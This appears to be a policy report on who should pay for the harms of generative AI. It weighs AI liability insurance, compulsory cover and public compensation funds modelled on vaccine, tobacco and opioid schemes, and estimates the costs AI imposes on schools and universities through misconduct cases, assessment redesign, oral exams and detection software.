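*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. She also said that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents, which weakens the case for copying the cyber questionnaires. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the gap in coverage, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

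Insurers have only partly retreated from covering AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention it. Trout notes that courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. An exclusion can also be hard to apply, because an insurer may be unable to prove that AI had anything to do with, say, a cyberattack.

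Meanwhile, some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues describe these products, among others:

| Product | What it is for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Backs a specific performance guarantee |
| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for AI errors, including invented facts | Up to $25 million |
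| AIUC AI Liability | Liability for failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| HSB AI Liability | Small businesses' liability for AI | Only for small businesses |
| Coalition Deepfake Response | The cost of responding to a deepfake | An addition to a cyber policy |

Leung and colleagues worked mainly from public descriptions, so the table lists the coverage that sellers advertise, and they may pay out less. AIUC's audit is the clearest example of an insurer demanding safeguards, but the product is too new for anyone to know whether the audit prevents harm.

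The largest developers need far more cover than these policies offer. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay authors five times as much, $1.5 billion, in a copyright settlement, some of it from its own funds. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, explains in Tufts Now that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear they could be enormous.

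When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company disclosed uncapped indemnities, or promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

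### Deepfakes in school and cyber policies

A cyber policy usually pays for hacked systems, stolen data and some kinds of fraud. It may not pay when a pupil puts a classmate's social media photograph through an image tool, because the pupil has not broken into the school's network. Coalition's addition comes closer to covering this case, but Leung and colleagues discuss it alongside fraud by criminals who impersonate executives, such as the 2024 fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A school that wanted similar cover would have to check that it applied to pictures of pupils.

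The school's liability policy matters if the depicted pupil sues the school for mishandling her complaint. Many such policies exclude or restrict claims about sexual abuse. A broad AI exclusion like Berkley's could lead to a further dispute over whether her claim concerns the picture or the school's response to it.

Her family may have its own cover, since some American home insurers sell an optional extra for cyberbullying that pays for counselling or legal help. The family of the pupil who made the picture will probably find that its home policy excludes deliberate harm.

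### Compulsory motor and nuclear cover

A government could require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as it does with drivers and nuclear plant operators. The requirement would stop careful companies from leaving the insurance pool and give victims a solvent insurer to claim from, up to the required limit.

Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, but the required amounts are small. Since 2025 California's minimum has been $30,000 for one person's injuries and $60,000 for everyone injured in an accident. The driver owes anything above that, and if he has no savings, the victim doesn't receive the rest unless she bought extra cover. Britain, by contrast, requires unlimited cover for injuries.

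The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without affordable insurance. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The private and shared layers together provide about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that point, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The scheme has therefore compensated people in practice, though never on the scale that the shared layer is meant to cover.

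### Whether insurers reduce harm

Nuclear insurers have at least been good at judging risk. Their engineers inspect each plant, and the surcharges they set match government safety reports fairly well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the federal regulator also inspects nuclear plants, so it is hard to know how much safer the insurers have made them.

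The evidence on driving is mixed. Trout cites a study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory, and concluded that wider cover led to more traffic deaths. Insured drivers seem to have taken less care because somebody else would pay. Most of them had no monitoring device, so their insurers learned little about how they drove until they crashed.

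Some of the best evidence for risk-based pricing comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, so that tank owners had to buy private insurance. Leaks fell by more than 20%, which suggests that companies respond when an insurer charges them less for safer equipment. The study compared insurance with a fund that did not charge by risk, so it does not show that insurance prevents more harm than liability alone.

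That works when the insurer can inspect the equipment and knows what makes it leak. A developer's safeguards are harder to inspect, and they change with every new model. Trout also reports that insurance against frequent, minor pollution has at best a weak benefit and sometimes makes pollution worse.

A liability insurer can also save money by helping customers avoid lawsuits rather than prevent harm. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Wolff which found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who conceal damaging information. Other research found that employment insurers focus on teaching employers how to avoid being sued. An AI insurer might similarly advise a client to keep fewer records of how people abuse its image tool. Strict liability would reduce that incentive, because hiding evidence of carelessness would no longer help the company.

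Trout concludes that insurers are most useful for catastrophic accidents. The proposal would require only the leading developers to buy cover, of roughly $2 billion or more, for named catastrophes, and would bar them from using insurers they own. Trout expects a broader requirement covering many small, frequent harms to achieve little, partly because insurers would spread their attention over too many customers. Most of the costs to schools, platforms and bystanders come from such smaller harms, so even a strong advocate of regulation by insurance offers little support for using it here.

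### Costs that insurance could reach

If a court or legislature first made AI companies liable, synthetic sexual imagery would be the best candidate for insurance. The loss to each victim can be large, and nobody can predict who the victims will be. An insurer could send test requests to an image tool and refuse cover, or charge more, if the tool produced the imagery. It could also pay a victim when the deployer was a small company without assets. It would probably not cover the person who deliberately made the picture, and it might refuse to cover a company that knew about the abuse and let it continue.

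Accidents caused by AI agents would also be insurable. If OpenAI were liable for the Wikidata outage of May 2026, its loss would resemble those from the software failures that technology companies already insure against. The steady load from crawlers is different because it predictably results from a company's decision to collect data. A contract that charges for access can deal with that load more cheaply than insurance can.

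Insurance would add little even if developers had to compensate universities for the costs that AI imposes on coursework. A developer would face a similar bill every year, so its premium would be roughly that bill plus the insurer's expenses, and paying the universities directly would cost less. For volunteers who sort through machine-written bug reports, each claim would be so small that an insurer could easily spend more checking it than paying it.

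## The case for public funding and compensation funds

When a fake sexual picture of a pupil spreads around her school, she needs counselling and someone to get the picture taken down within days, whether the maker of the image tool was careless, insured or impossible to trace. People who want taxpayers to bear the costs of generative AI start from cases like this. They believe governments already owe their people schooling, child protection and support for victims, so a new source of harm doesn't change who has to help. International law gives them some support. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, obliges governments to provide education, protect children from sexual exploitation and help abused children recover, whether or not anyone is found to be at fault.

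Basing compensation on fault can also be arbitrary. Suppose one boy uses a large company's app to make a harmful picture of a classmate, and another uses an open-weight model on his own computer to make one of her friend. Only the first girl has a company worth suing, though both suffered the same harm. A public scheme can treat them alike, just as a hospital sets a broken leg regardless of who caused the crash.

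A government can also act sooner than a court. New Mexico waited nearly three years for its abatement order against Meta, whereas a legislature can put money for counsellors into its next budget. The argument from public duty is weaker for some other costs, such as those of extra misconduct hearings at a wealthy private university, which few people would consider needy.

Public money can take the form of grants to institutions or payments to injured people. A grant pays for staff, training or equipment in advance, and the government can attach conditions to it. A payment compensates a person for a loss they have shown, and they can spend the money as they like. Grants suit the costs that AI imposes on coursework, since institutions bear them. People depicted in synthetic sexual imagery may need both, because a well-staffed helpline can get a picture removed but won't replace the wages someone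 lost while too distressed to work.

### Grants and new duties since 2025

Recent education grants have paid mostly for using AI and much less for repairing what it has disrupted. The U.S. Department of Education's *Applications for New Awards; Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2025) set aside $50 million for AI in higher education. Applicants could propose to teach students about AI, use AI tutoring and other tools in classrooms, or train future teachers to use AI. Neither of the two AI priorities mentions replacing essays that a chatbot can write. A university could perhaps include new exams under the general aim of measuring what students have learned, though this would stretch that aim. By January 2026 the department had awarded $169 million across AI and three unrelated themes. Its example of an AI project is a community college's plan to build AI tools into courses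 such as nursing.

England has similar priorities. The UK government is spending £23 million on testing classroom technology and has promised to train school staff to use AI safely. Education Business' *How AI and edtech reshaping classrooms* describes the testing as a four-year programme meant to reach more than 1,000 schools and colleges, so an even split would give each less than £6,000 a year. The government also provided £1 million to develop AI tools for marking and feedback, according to Education Business' *Guidance on AI-usage in schools published by DfE*. Faster marking would save teachers some time, but it doesn't establish who wrote the work.

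Australia has gone further on assessment, but through regulation. Every higher education provider gave the national regulator, TEQSA, an action plan on generative AI in July 2024. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how universities can make sure that students have learned the material, whether in every subject, across a whole degree or through a mixture of the two. TEQSA told vocational colleges in a presentation, *TAFE Talks* (2025), that it would increasingly consider how a provider manages AI when deciding on its registration and course accreditation. TEQSA doesn't fund universities, so it can't pay for any reforms it demands.

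Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools* gives districts a text they can adopt and resources for carrying it out. This saves districts drafting time, but teachers still have to spend time learning and enforcing the policy.

Some governments also pay for services that help people depicted in sexual images. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has had a basic budget of A$42.5 million a year since 2023 for all its work on online safety. It can order a website to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 24 hours, at no charge to the person depicted. The US Justice Department helps fund the national hotline for suspected child abuse imagery, and Britain's Home Office helps fund a helpline for adults. A 2024 directive requires European Union members to offer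 specialist support to victims of online violence by June 2027, at their own expense.

### What crime-victim schemes pay for

Many countries already compensate victims of crime, but they designed their schemes mainly for physical violence. Every American state has one. To receive federal support, a state must cover the medical costs of a physical injury, including counselling, as well as lost wages and funerals. States may cover more, but they don't have to pay for therapy for someone with no physical injury, or for a firm to find and remove pictures. Claimants must normally also cooperate with the police. The federal share of the money comes mainly from fines on convicted criminals rather than taxes.

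California's compensation fund covers emotional injury to minors when somebody distributes sexual pictures or video "in which the minor appears" without consent. Legislators added that provision in 2015, before phone apps could generate such pictures, and a claims officer could dispute whether a girl appears in a picture when only the face is hers. Britain's scheme covers violent crime and sexual assault, so it excludes most people depicted in synthetic images. A public inquiry recommended in 2022 that it cover online sexual abuse of children, but the government rejected the change in 2025.

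The closest model is a small American fund for victims of child sexual abuse imagery. Since 2018, federal law has allowed a victim to claim a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, after a federal court convicts someone of trafficking in pictures of her. Offenders pay into the fund, and it can also draw on federal criminal fines. The law's definition includes pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, so a girl in an AI-made picture could probably claim. But a picture that only shows her naked may not meet the definition, and a 15-year-old who makes such a picture of a classmate is unlikely to face a federal conviction. The fund doesn't cover pictures of adults.

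### The vaccine injury programme

A compensation fund pays people who prove they were harmed, without requiring them to sue the party at fault. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program is the best-known American example. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains that lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the vaccine market and led the others to raise prices. Congress created the programme in 1986 to compensate injured people while keeping the remaining manufacturers in business.

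Vaccine manufacturers pay an excise tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 a dose for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The tax goes into a trust fund, which held $4.66 billion in September 2025. In that fiscal year the fund earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million).

An injured person files a petition and her medical records with the US Court of Federal Claims. Government medical staff review them, and government lawyers say whether they contest the claim. One of eight special masters, who act much like judges, then decides whether she qualifies and how much she should receive.

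The Vaccine Injury Table makes many of these decisions easier. It lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, with a period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a shoulder injury begins within 48 hours of a flu jab, the law presumes that the jab caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For an injury outside the table, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), she needs a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. Petitioners don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless in either case.

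*Data & Statistics* (2026), published by HRSA, which runs the programme, counts 30,096 petitions up to 1 August 2026. Special masters and judges had decided 26,670 of them, and 13,310 had led to compensation. The success rate has risen considerably, to about 85% for petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025). Roughly 60% of all compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, so an award is poor evidence that a vaccine is dangerous.

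The programme has paid petitioners $5.02 billion and their lawyers $650 million. It normally pays the lawyers even when a claim fails, provided the claim was honest and had a reasonable basis. In fiscal year 2025, legal fees and costs made up about 31% of payments, compared with 11% over the programme's history. A petitioner can receive at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. Congress set that cap in 1986 and has never raised it, so inflation has removed about two thirds of its value.

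The programme is also much slower than Congress intended. Special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days, but HRSA says cases take two to three years on average. The law still allows only eight special masters, while petitions have grown from an average of 466 a year in 2005–14 to 1,238 a year in 2015–25, according to KFF.

In return for paying the tax, manufacturers get protection from lawsuits. Someone with a claim of more than $1,000 must go through the programme first. She can sue if she rejects the result or withdraws after 240 days. But the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that she can't sue over a vaccine's design. Some lawyers now treat the programme as a formality. The Congressional Research Service describes an attorney who filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine.

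Small differences in a fund's rules can greatly affect how many claimants qualify. A second federal programme covers vaccines and drugs used in emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines. It has no judges, doesn't pay lawyers and has no injury table for Covid-19. By March 2026 it had decided 7,423 claims and found only 135 (1.8%) eligible. Weaker claims may explain some of the gap between the two programmes, but KFF attributes it largely to differences between them, including the second programme's higher standard of proof.

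Whoever controls the vaccine injury table has considerable power over who gets paid. The US health secretary can revise it after consulting experts and the public. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, now holds that office. *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein) reports that he launched an initiative on vaccine injuries in October 2026.

### An equivalent for synthetic sexual imagery

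A fund for people depicted in synthetic sexual imagery could borrow the idea of a table but would need different rules.

| | Vaccine programme | Possible image fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | General taxes or a charge on image tools |
| Proof | A listed injury, or evidence that the vaccine caused another one | A sexual picture that shows the claimant, made or shared without her consent |
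| Who checks | Government medical staff and a special master | A hotline or police unit that can lawfully handle the picture |
| Payment | Individual losses, with a cap on pain and suffering | Counselling, removal and a fixed sum that depends on how widely the picture spread |
| Time | Two to three years on average | Days for removal, weeks for money |
| Suing the company | Restricted | Still allowed, minus what the fund has paid |

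Causation would be easier to settle for fake sexual pictures than for vaccines. Doctors can disagree for years about whether a vaccine caused an illness, but a fund could presume that a fake sexual picture distresses the person in it. Victims would not need the diagnosis that the European Union's new product liability rules would require.

Proving that a picture is synthetic would be harder. If the fund excluded real photographs, a woman might have to prove that a convincing picture of her is fake when she has already been unable to persuade her colleagues. The fund could avoid this by paying for all intimate images shared without consent, but AI companies would then object, with some justification, to financing payments for photographs that an ex-boyfriend took with an ordinary camera. Taxpayers could fund those payments instead.

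Fraud is a bigger risk here than in vaccine compensation, because anyone can make a fake picture of themselves in a minute and report it. Large cash awards would attract false claims, and strict checks would deter real victims. The fund could offer counselling and picture removal on request, since these are worth little to a fraudster, and reserve cash for cases where a hotline or the police have found that somebody else shared the picture.

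The total need not be large. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people a year each received $5,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of help, the fund would spend $70 million a year before administrative costs, about a third of what the vaccine programme paid out in fiscal year 2025.

There is little reason to give AI companies the protection from lawsuits that Congress gave vaccine makers. Congress feared losing vaccines that children needed. If liability drove an app that undresses people in photographs off the market, the public would lose nothing of value. The maker of a general image tool has a better claim to protection, but it can usually reduce its liability by blocking such abuse.

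### Where the tobacco and opioid money went

Public funding helps only if the money is spent on the harm it is meant to address. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to make annual payments to 46 states, which had sued largely to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The agreement didn't specify how the states should spend the money.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* calculates that the states will spend $728.6 million in fiscal year 2026 on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit. That is 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends and 3.4% of the states' $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue. Most of that revenue is tax, so the 3.4% figure makes the tobacco settlement look worse than it was. The group's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* puts settlement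 payments at about $7 billion. Even if those payments funded all the prevention spending, it would use only about a tenth of them.

LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags* reports that Kentucky directs none of the $94.4 million it received specifically to tobacco prevention. In Colorado, the largest share of the settlement money, 28.7%, pays for nurses to visit families at home, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2026). These may be good uses of public money, and a state that sued over old medical bills can reasonably regard the payments as a refund, but these uses do little to help smokers who want to quit.

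The opioid settlements came with stricter rules. Companies accused of fuelling the overdose crisis are expected to pay about $60 billion over nearly two decades. Governments that take the money must generally spend 85% of it on dealing with the crisis, including 70% on future efforts, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025). The Michigan Association of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Reporting and Spending Requirements* (2025) reproduces a clause from one settlement that applies the 85% over the settlement's full life rather than to each year, so a government could fall short for years before it broke the rule.

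So far, much more of the opioid money has gone to its intended purpose. KFF Health News' *How governments spent opioid settlement money* found that states and localities spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, including $1.1 billion for treatment, overdose-reversal drugs and housing programmes. Public records don't show what happened to about a fifth of the money.

In 2025 the total rose to about $3.7 billion. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) describes a database of some 17,500 uses of the money, including $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in West Virginia. Local officials control nearly half the money, and many have no background in addiction policy. Oversight is also weak. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) reports that New York has struggled to find an agency to act as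 watchdog.

A government can also obey the rules but defeat their purpose by supplanting, which means using new money to replace its own spending. Suppose a school district spends $500,000 a year on assessment, receives a $300,000 AI grant and cuts its own contribution by $300,000. It can account for every dollar of the grant, but its total spending on assessment is still $500,000.

*Supplantation in the Context of Opioid Settlement Funds* (Network for Public Health Law, 2024) quotes a Vermont law that forbids using settlement money to replace existing funding, but not every state has such a rule. *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness* (Pattani, 2026) found that New Brunswick, New Jersey, had reported $520,000 of homeless services as "budgetary offsets and allocations." *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a similar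 dispute over Washington, D.C.'s 2027 budget.

The opioid record is still short, and tobacco spending also looked better at first. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending* shows that states spent $749.7 million on prevention in 2002, more than they spend now even without adjusting for inflation, and then cut that spending by 39% over ten years. An AI fund for schools would need a narrow list of permitted uses, a ban on using the money to replace existing funding, and audits that continue after the legislators who created it leave office.

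### Recovering the money from industry

The main objection to public payment is that it gives the producer no reason to change. In the earlier image-tool example, the firm skipped its 4-cent safeguard when taxpayers compensated everyone it harmed. Public payment may even reduce the pressure on the firm, because victims who have received help have less reason to sue. Taxpayers, including some of the victims, would then be subsidising the product.

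Supporters reply that the fund can pay first and collect from industry later. The vaccine tax does this, but its rate depends on how many diseases a vaccine prevents rather than how many injuries it causes. Manufacturers' main incentive to make vaccines safer comes from regulators, who must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Image tools can be sold without a licence, so a flat charge on them would refill the fund without making them safer.

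The American oil spill fund uses a better method, in which it can pay people whom the spiller has not compensated within 90 days and then bill the spiller. An image fund that did the same would make the company's bill depend on the harm it had done. In the example, the firm installs its safeguard once it expects to pay for more than a third of that harm. A fund could recover that share more easily than individual victims could. If 5,000 people each have a $3,000 claim, hardly any will hire a lawyer, but a fund that has paid them all holds a $15 million claim.

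The fund would need a legal right to collect, because taking over a victim's claim recovers nothing if the company owes the victim nothing. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 created such a right for oil spills. It makes spillers liable for lost earnings even when the person who lost them owned none of the damaged property, and it lets state and local governments recover the net cost of extra public services. These provisions override the two rules that would probably defeat a school's claim against an AI developer, and a legislature could write similar ones for schools. But universities can seldom trace an essay to a chatbot the way investigators can often trace oil to a ship, so the money for coursework costs would have to come from taxpayers or a levy on the whole industry.

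## What generative AI costs schools and universities

Whoever pays schools and universities for the costs of generative AI will need to know how large those costs are. Published figures are a poor guide, because most cover only one kind of cost and almost all come from universities. It matters just as much whether a cost is additional, meaning that the institution would not have borne it anyway, and whether AI caused it. A hearing over a chatbot essay is not an additional cost if the student would otherwise have copied from a website and had the same hearing. Causation is uncertain because other things also affect cheating, such as online exams and students' money worries.

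The costs fall into five groups: handling misconduct cases, redesigning assessments, supervising exams and oral tests, buying detectors and other AI software, and responding to fake images of pupils and staff.

### Misconduct cases

The figure of $196 million a year for the United States, used earlier to size a levy, comes from *The financial impact of AI on institutions through breaches of academic integrity*, by Khaleel, Harte and Borthwick Saddler of Edinburgh Napier University's Business School. The paper draws on 2,075 cases since 2019. On average, a case took 56 minutes of academic time and 106 minutes of administrative time, including spotting the work, reporting it, holding a viva (an oral examination about the work) where necessary, and writing up the result.

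A university with 1,000 cases a year would therefore spend about 2,700 staff hours on them. At £41.42 an hour for academics and £32.05 for administrators, that comes to £95,181, or roughly £95 a case. Khaleel and colleagues scale this up to £12.4 million a year for the UK's public universities, which implies about 130 universities with 1,000 cases each. At $1.25 to the pound, the American figure implies about 1,600 such institutions. It also depends on all of them holding Scottish-style vivas and paying staff at Scottish rates.

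The minutes are the most reliable part of the estimate because they come from real cases, but they may be too low. A viva usually lasts half an hour and needs an academic and an academic integrity officer. If the officer is also an academic, the viva alone takes 60 minutes of academic time, more than the 56-minute average for a whole case. That average may include cases that never reached a viva. It leaves out the time of the accused student and of the students' union representative who attends.

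The assumption of 1,000 cases per university looks too high. Over two years, the University of Stirling had 1,827 cases and the University of Edinburgh 1,552, so neither averaged 1,000 a year. Abertay University had 184 in 2022/23.

The weakest part of the estimate is its link to AI. Most universities did not record AI cases separately, so the estimate in effect attributes every misconduct case to AI. At two universities, however, most of the increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On Heriot-Watt University's overseas and online courses, cases rose from 323 in 2020/21 to 901 in 2021/22, then only to 952 in 2022/23. At Glasgow Caledonian University, they rose from 422 to 742 and then fell to 711 over the same years. Khaleel and colleagues point out that some AI writing and paraphrasing tools were already on sale before ChatGPT, and concede that AI may not explain the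 whole increase. The pandemic, which moved many exams online, is at least as plausible an explanation for the earlier jump.

Later counts record AI cases separately. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* drew on freedom of information requests to the 24 research universities of the Russell Group. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, suspected AI cases rose from 10 to 89 at Queen Mary, University of London, and from 36 to 130 at Glasgow. Some other universities reported only a handful. The Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat* found that 298 of the 416 cases at Irish universities came from Galway. Galway is one of the few that keep a specific count of AI cases, so its high share may not mean that its students cheat more.

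The broadest British count that I would put beside the Edinburgh Napier estimate is the Guardian's, from June 2025.

The newspaper requested data from 155 universities, and 131 supplied some. They confirmed nearly 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Early figures for 2024–25 suggested a rate of about 7.5. More than a quarter of the universities still had no separate category for AI cheating in 2023–24, so the true number was higher.

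The table applies Edinburgh Napier's time and pay per case to these counts.

| Cases counted | Cases a year | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at each of 130 universities | 130,000 | 351,000 | £12.4 million |
| Confirmed AI cases, 2023–24 | 7,000 | 19,000 | £0.7 million |
| The same, plus one unproven case for each | 14,000 | 38,000 | £1.3 million |
| Confirmed AI cases at the early 2024–25 rate | 10,300 | 28,000 | £1.0 million |

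Even these smaller sums may not be extra costs. The Guardian found that confirmed cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and early figures for 2024–25 pointed to about 8.5. Adding the 7.5 AI cases gives 16 per 1,000, still below the earlier 19 for plagiarism alone. Many students seem to have switched from copying to using chatbots, and universities replaced plagiarism hearings with AI hearings. But an AI case may take longer, because a plagiarism checker can show the copied source and no tool can do the same for a chatbot essay.

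Caseloads are also a poor measure of how much cheating goes on. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers under invented students' names, markers failed to flag 94% of them. In *Our new study found AI is wreaking havoc on uni assessments* (Corbin, Boud and colleagues, 2025), one of the teachers interviewed said that staff lacked the resources to detect everything and write up the breaches. A university that stops looking for cheating will spend less on misconduct cases, but its degrees will be less reliable.

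American evidence is mostly opinion. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* questioned 1,057 faculty members in November 2025. Of these, 78% said cheating had increased on their campus since generative AI became widely available, and 73% had dealt with a case involving AI. In EDUCAUSE's *The Assessment Debate in an AI World*, Hans van Oostrom, who oversees AI education at the University of Florida, describes a dean of students' office "overflowing" with AI cases. He says the cases come from courses that ban AI but have not changed their assignments for decades.

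### Redesigning assessments

Changing the assignments also takes time, probably much more in total. The latest round of Time for Class, an annual survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners, reached more than 3,000 students, instructors and administrators at over 750 American colleges in April and May 2026, according to the firm's *Must Read Papers Higher Ed June 12, 2026* (2026). About half were instructors, and 47% of instructors were changing how they design assessments because of AI, according to Every Learner Everywhere's *Time for Class 2026 Highlights the Intersection of AI-Integrated Assessment*.

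D2L's *How Faculty Respond to AI in Assessment Is Defining Student Outcomes* divides them further. About 24% were building AI into their assignments, for example by having students criticise a chatbot's answer, while 23% were returning to supervised formats. The other 54% had changed little. The survey found that the first group had more engaged students, but D2L, which helped produce it, sells teaching software with AI features and so has an interest in that finding. Instructors also chose their own approach, and those with small classes of keen students may find it easier to experiment.

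These surveys don't measure hours, but a rough calculation suggests the cost could be large. American colleges employ about 1.5 million faculty. If 47% of them each spent five hours a year on redesign, at $60 an hour, their time would be worth about $210 million, more than the whole American estimate for misconduct cases. Rewriting a course probably takes more than five hours.

It is harder to say whether AI caused this work. Van Oostrom believes that many instructors made their assessments easier to administer during the pandemic and never changed them back, so reform was "long overdue". Ransome, in *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education*, also argues that AI exposed existing problems. If they are right, universities should have done some of this work anyway. For that part, AI is responsible only for the cost of doing it a few years early, which is much less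 than the full cost.

Instructors who revise an assignment because of AI may have to revise it again as chatbots improve. An assignment that the chatbots of 2024 could not complete may be easy for those of 2026. Mohamed (2026), in *Of the five stages of AI grief*, calls this work an "unfunded mandate", because universities expect academics to do it with no reduction in their administrative duties or class sizes.

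Universities are also assessing students more often. Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘at risk of over-assessing’ in response to AI* (2025) reports that British students' graded assignments rose from 5 a semester in 2020 to 5.8 in 2025, and their practice assignments from 2.5 to 4.1. Josh Freeman, who co-wrote the underlying report, thinks universities may be testing more often because they trust each result less. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London suggests that they may instead have split large assignments into stages. Either change would create more marking. However, the comparison starts in 2020, so it also covers the pandemic.

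### Supervised exams and oral tests

Corbin and colleagues interviewed 20 teachers who had changed their assessments because of AI, all at one large Australian university. One calculated that giving 250 students one ten-minute oral exam each would take 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. At Edinburgh Napier's hourly rate for academics, that would cost about £1,700.

However, that figure doesn't subtract the time saved on marking essays. Usher estimated that marking an essay takes roughly 10 minutes, so marking 250 essays would also take 42 hours. If the examiner gives each mark on the spot, an oral exam takes extra staff time only for scheduling, breaks, absences and any second examiner. A second examiner alone would double the staff time. The total also depends on class size. In VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams*, Kyle Maclean of Ivey Business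 School in Canada says it can take up to 20 hours to examine all the students.

Some universities are accepting the extra work of oral exams. Gecker (2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell University where students must defend their work aloud to an instructor. Other universities are looking for oral exams that take less time. Times Higher Education's *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating* proposes orally examining perhaps 10% of students on their written work. For the class of 250, that would add about four hours to the marking. Most students who cheat would not be examined, so the method depends on the threat of selection to deter them.

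Panos Ipeirotis at New York University had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each. The Decoder reports that the software cost $15 in all, compared with $750 for two human graders at student-assistant rates. The $15 does not include the time to set up the exam and check its results. Even so, if AI examiners prove reliable, estimates based on 42 hours of a lecturer's time will soon be out of date.

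Supervised written exams are cheaper than orals. Using invented but plausible figures, six invigilators each paid £15 an hour for three hours could supervise 250 students for £270, excluding the room and separate arrangements for disabled students. Marking exams would replace marking essays, so the financial cost of returning to exams is modest for many courses. The greater loss may be educational, since a two-hour exam cannot test whether a student can research a subject over several weeks.

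Schools can supervise writing more easily than universities can, because pupils are already in a classroom with a teacher. A school that moves essays from home into lessons pays nobody extra, but it loses teaching time.

### Detectors, AI tools and false accusations

Detection software is cheap for a large institution. The news site CalMatters reported that California State University, which has about 460,000 students, paid the software company Turnitin an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, or about 35 cents a student. The university also agreed to pay OpenAI $16.9 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for students and staff.

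The payment to OpenAI shouldn't be counted with spending on detectors, because the university bought a service it wanted. Universities are under some pressure to make such purchases, since students with money can buy better tools than their classmates. D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It* reports that 39% of American students in the 2026 survey paid for AI themselves, up from 29% a year earlier. But a university that buys access for everyone also gets the benefits, so only detectors clearly count as a defence against other people's use of AI.

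The greater harm from detectors comes from their mistakes. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that foreign students had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have since improved. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram, the best of those they tested, wrongly flagged almost none of the longer human-written passages.

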